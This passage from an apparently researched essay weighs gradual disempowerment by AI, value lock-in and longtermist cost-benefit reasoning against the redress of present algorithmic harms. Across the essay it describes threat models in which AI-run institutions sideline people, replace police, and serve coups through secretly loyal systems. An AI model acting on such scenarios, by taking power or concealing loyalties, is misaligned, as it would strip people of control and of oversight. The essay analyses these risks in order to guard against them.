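Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than they are now, with less crime and better public services, but they decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run industries outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities. Kasirzadeh's path ends when institutions stop working, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account they might work extremely well for purposes that people no longer choose. That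 would make the loss of control harder to notice, and harder to reverse once institutions no longer depended on people for anything.

The resulting imbalance would mainly be between people in general and the institutions that AI runs. Differences among people might even shrink. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the more familiar worry that a few people will control AI, but they think power could pass to AI systems at the expense of nearly everyone.

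In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so well-aligned AI could run things better and even increase people's effective control. He also asks whether society could deal with the problems as they emerge. The first point is reasonable if the AI acts for the public, but a well-aligned AI could instead serve a ministry or company that neglects the public. Waiting is safe only if voters and workers would still have some leverage when the problems emerge.

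### Which present harms the arguments need

| Argument | What it needs from the present |
|---|---|
| AI-run institutions that preserve their goals | No existing harm |
| Lock-in escape velocity | A group with a temporary but secure hold on power |
| Permanent wealth gaps | A gap in wealth that survives until machines replace labour |
| Accumulative collapse | Widespread damage to security, trust, jobs and rights |
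| Gradual disempowerment | No existing harm |

A society with no unfair algorithms could still build an institution that never changed. Gradual disempowerment can also start from a fair society. Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that today's institutions serve people's preferences fairly well, and they set aside in a footnote whether those institutions are just. But present inequality could affect who loses influence first, since people with savings or political connections can hold out longer than people who have only their labour to withdraw.

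Only the accumulative hypothesis treats a broad range of present-day harms as causes of a permanent catastrophe, and unfair decisions play only a small part in it. Kasirzadeh lists discrimination among AI's social risks and cites the study of the American hospital algorithm as an example. But the MISTER scenario doesn't list discrimination as a separate risk. It appears only as unfair profiling, one of several violations of rights, and the cyberattack, the market crash and the failed response could all happen without it. Discrimination might contribute more than the scenario suggests, because people whom officials have treated unfairly for years may not trust them in an emergency. Researchers could look for this effect in the Dutch and Australian benefits scandals.

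### Whether people would resist

Jedlička criticises the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out resistance. In Jedlička's view, how people respond to AI depends on what they believe it is doing to them, and those beliefs can lead to organised opposition. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The workers whom AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the English machine-breakers were.

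Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which expectations of advanced AI provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives. A forecast of disaster could therefore lead people to prevent it. Laws and political systems also differ between the United States, the European Union and China, so a single worldwide slide towards disempowerment seems unlikely.

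These scenarios include some opposing forces, so the charge that they contain only reinforcing feedback is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and calls it an open question when opposing forces can no longer contain a growing crisis. Kasirzadeh also describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, regulation and revolution, and explain why each could become less effective.

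The main disagreement is about timing. Resistance can change the outcome while governments and firms still need people, but it may fail once AI has replaced the police. Jedlička concedes that a suppressed revolt could set a society's path permanently. There is some evidence for both possibilities. Facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest in China, while the American elections of 2026 showed that a wealthy industry can still lose.

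### Whether goals would stay fixed

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that rulers could preserve their values even if nobody resisted. He points out that companies, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it usually changes or stops working properly. Immortality does not stop competition either, since immortal beings could compete with each other indefinitely. Hanson concludes that permanent lock-in requires one power to take over the world. He thinks only a sudden leap in which one AI overtakes everyone else comes close to explaining how this could happen, but he considers such a leap unlikely.

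Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that drift in ordinary organisations is a weaker guide to drift in AI-run institutions than it looks, because companies and nations can't restore their founders from a backup or test thousands of copies of each employee. They admit that they can't rule out every source of drift.

MacAskill later argued that lock-in doesn't always require one power to take over the world. Rival countries could have AI enforce a treaty between them, or defence could become so much easier than attack that borders stopped moving. A defensive advantage could last especially long in space. If governments auctioned other star systems, the richest buyers might keep them indefinitely, so wealth gaps at the time of the auction would have enormous and lasting effects. This argument depends on no later technology making conquest easy again.

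Hanson also expects any power that dominated Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end a lock-in. A limit of a billion years makes little difference to whether an inequality is effectively permanent.

MacAskill has suggested limiting competition between countries and ideologies so that humanity has time to reflect before it settles on any values. Hanson's most practical objection is that a central power strong enough to do this could itself impose permanent values. Similarly, a global authority that could prevent anyone from locking in a wealth gap would also be well placed to lock in one that favoured its own supporters.

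### From possible to probable

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment and insist that every step towards either needs its own evidence. Evidence that AI can cause serious harm doesn't show that the harm will spread, that safeguards will fail or that recovery will be impossible.

A wealth gap caused by an unfair algorithm would become permanent only if it lasted until the transition to advanced AI, machines replaced nearly all labour, governments declined to redistribute, and property rights then held indefinitely. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, the total is about 41%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and moderate disagreement about each step produces large disagreement about the result.

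Published estimates of the wider risks are personal judgements. MacAskill expects the range of possible futures, measured by the variance in their value, to narrow by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That figure covers every kind of lasting change, good and bad, so it isn't the probability that inequality will become permanent. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that the risks particular to gradual disempowerment are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

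Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a general reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If society has even a small, constant chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one in the end. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% within a thousand years and more than 99.9% within ten thousand. But that state could be equal or unequal, and the groups that are ahead today may not be ahead by then.

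## What the evidence implies for setting priorities

A funder with a limited budget may have to choose between helping the victims of a benefits scandal and guarding against a permanent seizure of power. The scandal's harm is certain and severe, and lasts for some years. The seizure of power may never happen, but its effects could last as long as civilisation. Researchers disagree about how to compare the two, and some doubt that a single scale can measure both.

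### Significance, persistence and contingency

In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) calculate the total effect of an event by multiplying three numbers. Significance is how good or bad a state of affairs is per year. Persistence is how many years it lasts. Contingency is the share of those years in which it would not have existed without the event.

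Significance is averaged only over the years of harm that a decision adds. Suppose a harm does 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of damage in four successive years, and would have occurred in the second and third years regardless of the decision. Persistence is 4 years, contingency is 1/2, and significance is 4.5, the average of the first and last years. The product of the three is 9, the total damage that the decision added.

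The table applies the framework to two invented harms: a benefits scandal with a slow aftermath, and a law that stops courts hearing appeals against automated decisions. The law does less harm each year than the scandal because most of the decisions are correct. Its contingency is one half, roughly the same as in the close referendums.

| Harm | Cost per year | Years | Contingency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
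| Benefits scandal | 100 | 15 | 2/3 | 1,000 |
| Courts lose the power to hear appeals | 10 | 300 | 1/2 | 1,500 |
| The same, but a later government restores the power | 10 | 50 | 1/2 | 250 |

In any given year, the scandal is ten times worse than the courts' loss of power, so the ranking depends on how long the courts stay powerless, which is also the hardest number to estimate.

Multiplying a harm's average severity by its average duration underestimates the expected damage when more severe harms tend to last longer. Suppose a harm is equally likely to do 1 unit of damage a year for one year or 100 units a year for 100 years. The average is 50.5 units a year and the average duration is 50.5 years, so multiplying them gives about 2,550 units. But the expected damage is half of 1 plus half of 10,000, or about 5,000 units. MacAskill and colleagues therefore adjust their definitions under uncertainty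 so that the product still equals the expected value. The adjustment matters for power because a harm that silences critics is likely to be both worse and harder to end.

### What a small chance of permanence adds

Suppose a harm costs *V* a year and has the same chance, *h*, of ending each year. The expected total is

*V* + *V*(1 − *h*) + *V*(1 − *h*)² + … = *V* / *h*

A harm with a 10% chance of ending each year (*h*) does an expected total of 10*V* in damage, and one with a 1% chance does 100*V*. The totals are the same for a gap that shrinks by a fixed share each year, if *h* is that share, 1 − *r*. The close referendums imply an *h* of about 0.9%, which gives a total of roughly 110*V*.

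Suppose someone is 99% sure that *h* is 1%, but allows a 1% chance that it is one in a million. The likely case contributes 99*V* to the expected harm, and the unlikely case contributes 10,000*V*, about 99% of the total. Averaging the two values of *h* before calculating the harm would give an *h* of 0.99% and a total of only 101*V*, about a hundredth of the correct figure.

Preventing a harm is worth less than *V*/*h* if something similar would soon have happened anyway. If the harm has a 10% chance of ending each year, and a government that avoided it would have a 5% chance each year of ending up with a similar one, the two rates add up to roughly 15%, so prevention is worth just under 7*V* instead of 10*V*.

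### Tarsney's challenge to longtermism

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses this kind of calculation to test the objection that, even if the far future matters enormously, people may be so bad at predicting their effects on it that near-term effects should still decide what they do.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to reduce the risk of human extinction. Tarsney cautiously assumes that if all of humanity worked only on reducing this risk for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by about 2 in 100 trillion.

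If people stay on Earth, Tarsney values their survival at 6 billion healthy years per year. Multiplying this by the tiny change in probability gives an expected benefit of 0.00012 healthy years per year. The total expected benefit is that figure divided by *h*, the yearly chance of any event that cancels the benefit, such as a later extinction or the rise of another civilisation that would have replaced humanity. The total exceeds 10,000 healthy years only if *h* is below about one in 83 million. If people settle other stars, the future becomes so much larger that *h* need only be below about one in 7,400.

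The first threshold is very demanding, and the second is plausible but far from certain. But uncertainty strengthens the case for reducing extinction risk. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one in a thousand chance that *h* is one in a million or less. The extinction work is then worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes, but nearly all of that value depends on both conditions being true, which has a one in a million chance. The money also has only a 2 in 100 trillion chance of preventing extinction.

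Many people think expected value reasoning goes wrong when such remote possibilities determine the choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Tarsney suggests measuring it by removing the best and worst outcomes, up to some small probability, and seeing whether the choice changes. In the earlier example, dropping the 1% possibility reduces the expected loss from the harm from about 10,100*V* to 100*V*. But philosophers disagree about how small a probability must be before people may ignore it. Tarsney concludes that the objection is serious but not fatal to longtermism, and that the case for longtermism may depend on tolerating fanaticism.

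For harms that might lock in, the lack of measurements is a bigger problem than the size of the probability. A 1% chance isn't especially small, and people insure their houses against less, but insurers have records of fires. Suppose historians found 100 unjust institutions that had each lasted a century, and none had ended. That record would still have a 37% chance of occurring if *h*, the annual chance that such an institution ends, were one in ten thousand, so it could not establish that *h* was one in a million. The expected harm differs a hundredfold between those two values. No historical dataset can settle which is right, so anyone who picks the smaller one is assuming the conclusion that follows from it.

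Ignoring the possibility of permanent harm would also be a guess, since it assigns that harm a probability of zero. A more cautious approach is to look for actions that are worthwhile at the values of *h* that history supports, and to count any protection they offer against permanent harm as a further reason to take them.

### Whether everything but extinction washes out

The washing-out objection amounts to the claim that *h* is never tiny for the effects of ordinary actions. At an *h* of 1%, less than 1% of a harm's total damage occurs more than 500 years after the harm begins, so the distant future can be left out of the decision.

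Many longtermists think that extinction, unlike most events, would have lasting effects, because nobody would be left to reverse it. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* calls existential catastrophes a clear example of effects that don't simply fade over time. Tarsney suspects that reforms of institutions and values have a higher *h* than extinction does, because later generations can undo a reform fairly easily, or carry it out themselves if the first attempt fails. On this view, someone concerned with the distant future should prioritize preventing extinction over reforming unfair institutions.

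MacAskill disputes the exception in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. If the replacements were as good as humanity on average, the value of preventing extinction might be 75% lower than it first seems.

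MacAskill makes a related point about AI takeover. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who calls the takeover a long-term disaster must think that civilisation would be worse than a human one. He asks why people who can judge that can't also judge whether a world dominated by one country would be better or worse than a world dominated by another.

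This is a good reply to people who prioritize takeover risk and call all political outcomes unpredictable. It is a much weaker argument for prioritizing ordinary algorithmic fairness, because a biased lending model seldom affects who will control the institutions that MacAskill expects to last.

### The case for putting present harms first

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. They accept that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks, but they oppose multiplying a 1% chance by an almost unlimited number of future lives, because no present concern could ever outweigh the result. They add that the probabilities come from experts' opinions about events without precedent, not from repeated trials like coin tosses.

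Their main objection is moral. Benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, and dignity and justice don't become less important because they are hard to quantify. On this view, a parent whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued has a claim to redress however long the damage lasts, though lasting damage may make the wrong worse.

The argument from rights is a strong reason to compensate victims and stop known abuses. It is less helpful to an agency choosing which of two abuses to investigate first, since both violate rights. The argument also applies to the distant future, because a regime that permanently denied people a vote would violate rights in every generation.

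Müller and Spielkamp also argue, on the longtermists' own terms, that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could stop countries from cooperating, which could leave them unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They acknowledge that this suspected bias needs empirical research, but the route itself also needs evidence. If each of its three steps had a 20% chance, the chance of all three happening would be less than 1%, so this argument too relies on small probabilities that nobody has measured.

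### Work that might serve both sides

Other researchers think the division between near-term and long-term concerns is a mistake. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early case for connecting the two groups in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the labels combine several separate questions, including how advanced the technology is, how far into the future its effects extend, and how certain and extreme those effects are. Neither label describes the hospital algorithm well, because it used simple technology and did well-documented harm, but an illness that it left untreated could last for life.

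The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead. A technology's effects are hard to predict before it is well developed, and the technology is hard to change afterwards, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Looking 5 to 15 years ahead might avoid both difficulties. The article warns that bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme inequality. That is possible, but the economic data give little sign that the companies' power comes from unfair decisions.

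Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis gives longtermists a further reason to care about present harms, provided that those harms weaken society's ability to recover from shocks. Müller and Spielkamp doubt that the two sides can cooperate while longtermists use a method that always ranks extinction first. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggest they could cooperate through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. One person might want independent audits because refused applicants deserve an explanation, and another because a company could hide dangerous behaviour in a model. Both can support the same law without agreeing on how much the far future matters. The agreement would be harder to maintain once they had to divide a fixed budget for auditors.

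### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The dispute matters more if attention to one kind of risk takes away from the other, as critics say it does. *Big bang, low bar* replies to the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called warnings of doomsday a diversion by people who are themselves investing heavily in AI.

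Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break this argument into two steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to future systems. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment grew, with funding for generative AI rising almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that warnings caused it. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. They also note that many academics and others with no stake in AI companies signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk. Although one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, they are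 right that the evidence is missing.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

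As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
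| AI's capacity to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | Not comparable | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they occur (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Distraction should have made the changes negative, and only one is. That decrease narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The only significant change after that correction was an increase of 0.18. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

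This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias, at least for a few minutes. But a person can rate both risks highly, while a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Müller and Spielkamp report that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is a lot of money, but to show that it was diverted from work on algorithmic bias, researchers would need to know what the donors would have funded instead. If they would have funded malaria nets, work on algorithmic bias lost no money.

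Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for advocacy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people worried about extinction have a practical reason to support work on nearer harms.

### What each remedy protects

Some remedies affect more harms than others. Suppose 50 unfair systems are in use, each causing harm *V* a year, with a 10% chance of ending each year. Their expected total harm is 500*V*.

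| Action | Effect | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one model | Ends one harm now | 10*V* |
| Audit all 50 systems | Doubles each harm's yearly chance of ending to 20% | 250*V* |
| Pass an audit law that 5% of users obey | The same, for 5% of the systems | 12.5*V* |
| Cut the chance that someone disables correction by 1 percentage point | Makes it less likely that *h* falls to 0.1% for all 50 | 495*V* |
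| Cut that chance by 0.01 points | The same, but a hundredth as much | 5*V* |

Only the 5% has a basis in data, since it is close to the share of employers for whom researchers found published audits under New York City's law. But the arithmetic still shows the main trade-off. If someone disabled the courts, regulators and press, the loss from each harm would be 1,000*V* instead of 10*V*, so even a small reduction in the chance of that is worth a lot. Whether the action does more good than fixing one model depends on how much it changes that chance, which campaigners seldom know.

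Fixing a model is the most certain of these actions and often the cheapest, but it saves less than 10*V* if the harm is entrenched. Compensation remedies the damage that remains. It does nothing about the other 49 systems, except perhaps make their owners more careful, so a calculation of future savings will undervalue it. The stronger reason for compensation is that the victims are owed it. Paying early also helps stop a temporary loss from becoming a lasting one, so the delays in the Dutch and Australian schemes are themselves harmful.

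Rights of appeal and audit protect people from harms that nobody has found yet, including harms from future systems. They complement each other, since appeals suit false debts and audits can find unfair rankings. Appeals failed many victims of the Dutch and Australian scandals, but they would protect more people if tribunals published their rulings and agencies had to apply those rulings to similar cases.

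Limits on concentrated control protect the mechanisms for correcting harms. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that leaders could stage a coup using AI systems loyal only to them, or secretly loyal to someone else. It proposes requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and testing whether it does. It also suggests buying military AI from several suppliers and having more than one branch of government oversee it. These measures would not help someone refused a loan by an algorithm, and the essay acknowledges that many of its ideas could prove misguided or even harmful.

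Audit and appeal rights most deserve support from both sides. They help identifiable people now, and their value doesn't depend on a one-in-a-million probability estimate. They would also make it harder for a government or company to hide how it uses AI to gain power. But they aren't enough against a determined ruler, who could ignore an auditor's report. People who assign a high probability to an AI-enabled coup therefore have reason to prioritize direct limits on control.

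### Neglected problems and what they cost

Charitable funders often judge a problem by its importance, tractability (how easily people can make progress) and neglectedness (how little work others are doing). The researcher Holden Karnofsky proposed this scheme, and MacAskill and colleagues use significance, persistence and contingency to estimate importance. Neglectedness matters because the easiest work usually gets done first. In a simple model, each doubling of total spending brings the same progress, so an extra $1 million achieves about ten times as much in a field that has received $10 million as in one that has received $100 million.

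MacAskill and colleagues point out that neglectedness is an advantage only where additional work achieves less than earlier work. Audits may not fit this pattern. The first few could achieve little if no regulator acts on them, while later ones achieve more by adding up to a case that officials can't dismiss. The US government's retreat from the disparate-impact doctrine makes discrimination more neglected but also less tractable. Money may therefore go further in states such as Illinois, where a finding of discrimination can still have legal consequences. Forethought says that plenty of people work against autocracy in general, but that they often neglect the ways advanced AI could assist it.

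Prevention can be much cheaper than repair. Robodebt has cost the Australian government about three times what it wrongly collected, and a proper legal check before launch would have cost very little. But this comparison overstates the savings from prevention, because governments would have to check many harmless systems to stop one like Robodebt.

### Remedies that outlast their purpose

A mistaken remedy can persist as easily as a mistaken rule. Where the quota in Coate and Loury's model backfires, for example, making it permanent would permanently keep employers' expectations low for the workers it was meant to help. Advanced AI increases this danger because it might enforce a law exactly as written long after everyone had seen the flaw.

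Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

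Expiry dates help only if legislators can tell good rules from bad ones. Suppose each rule expires after 20 years unless they renew it. If they renew good rules 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time, good rules last 200 years on average and bad ones about 29. If they can't tell the difference and renew half of each, both kinds last 40 years on average. And if the people who profit from bad rules control the legislature, bad rules could last 200 years and good ones about 29.

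Expiry dates therefore suit rules that nobody yet knows how to write well, such as those on who may own resources in space or what rights AI systems should have. They are riskier for a right to appeal against an automated decision. The officials and companies whose decisions people challenge would have a reason to let that right lapse, and the people who need it most would often be too poor or too few to get it renewed.
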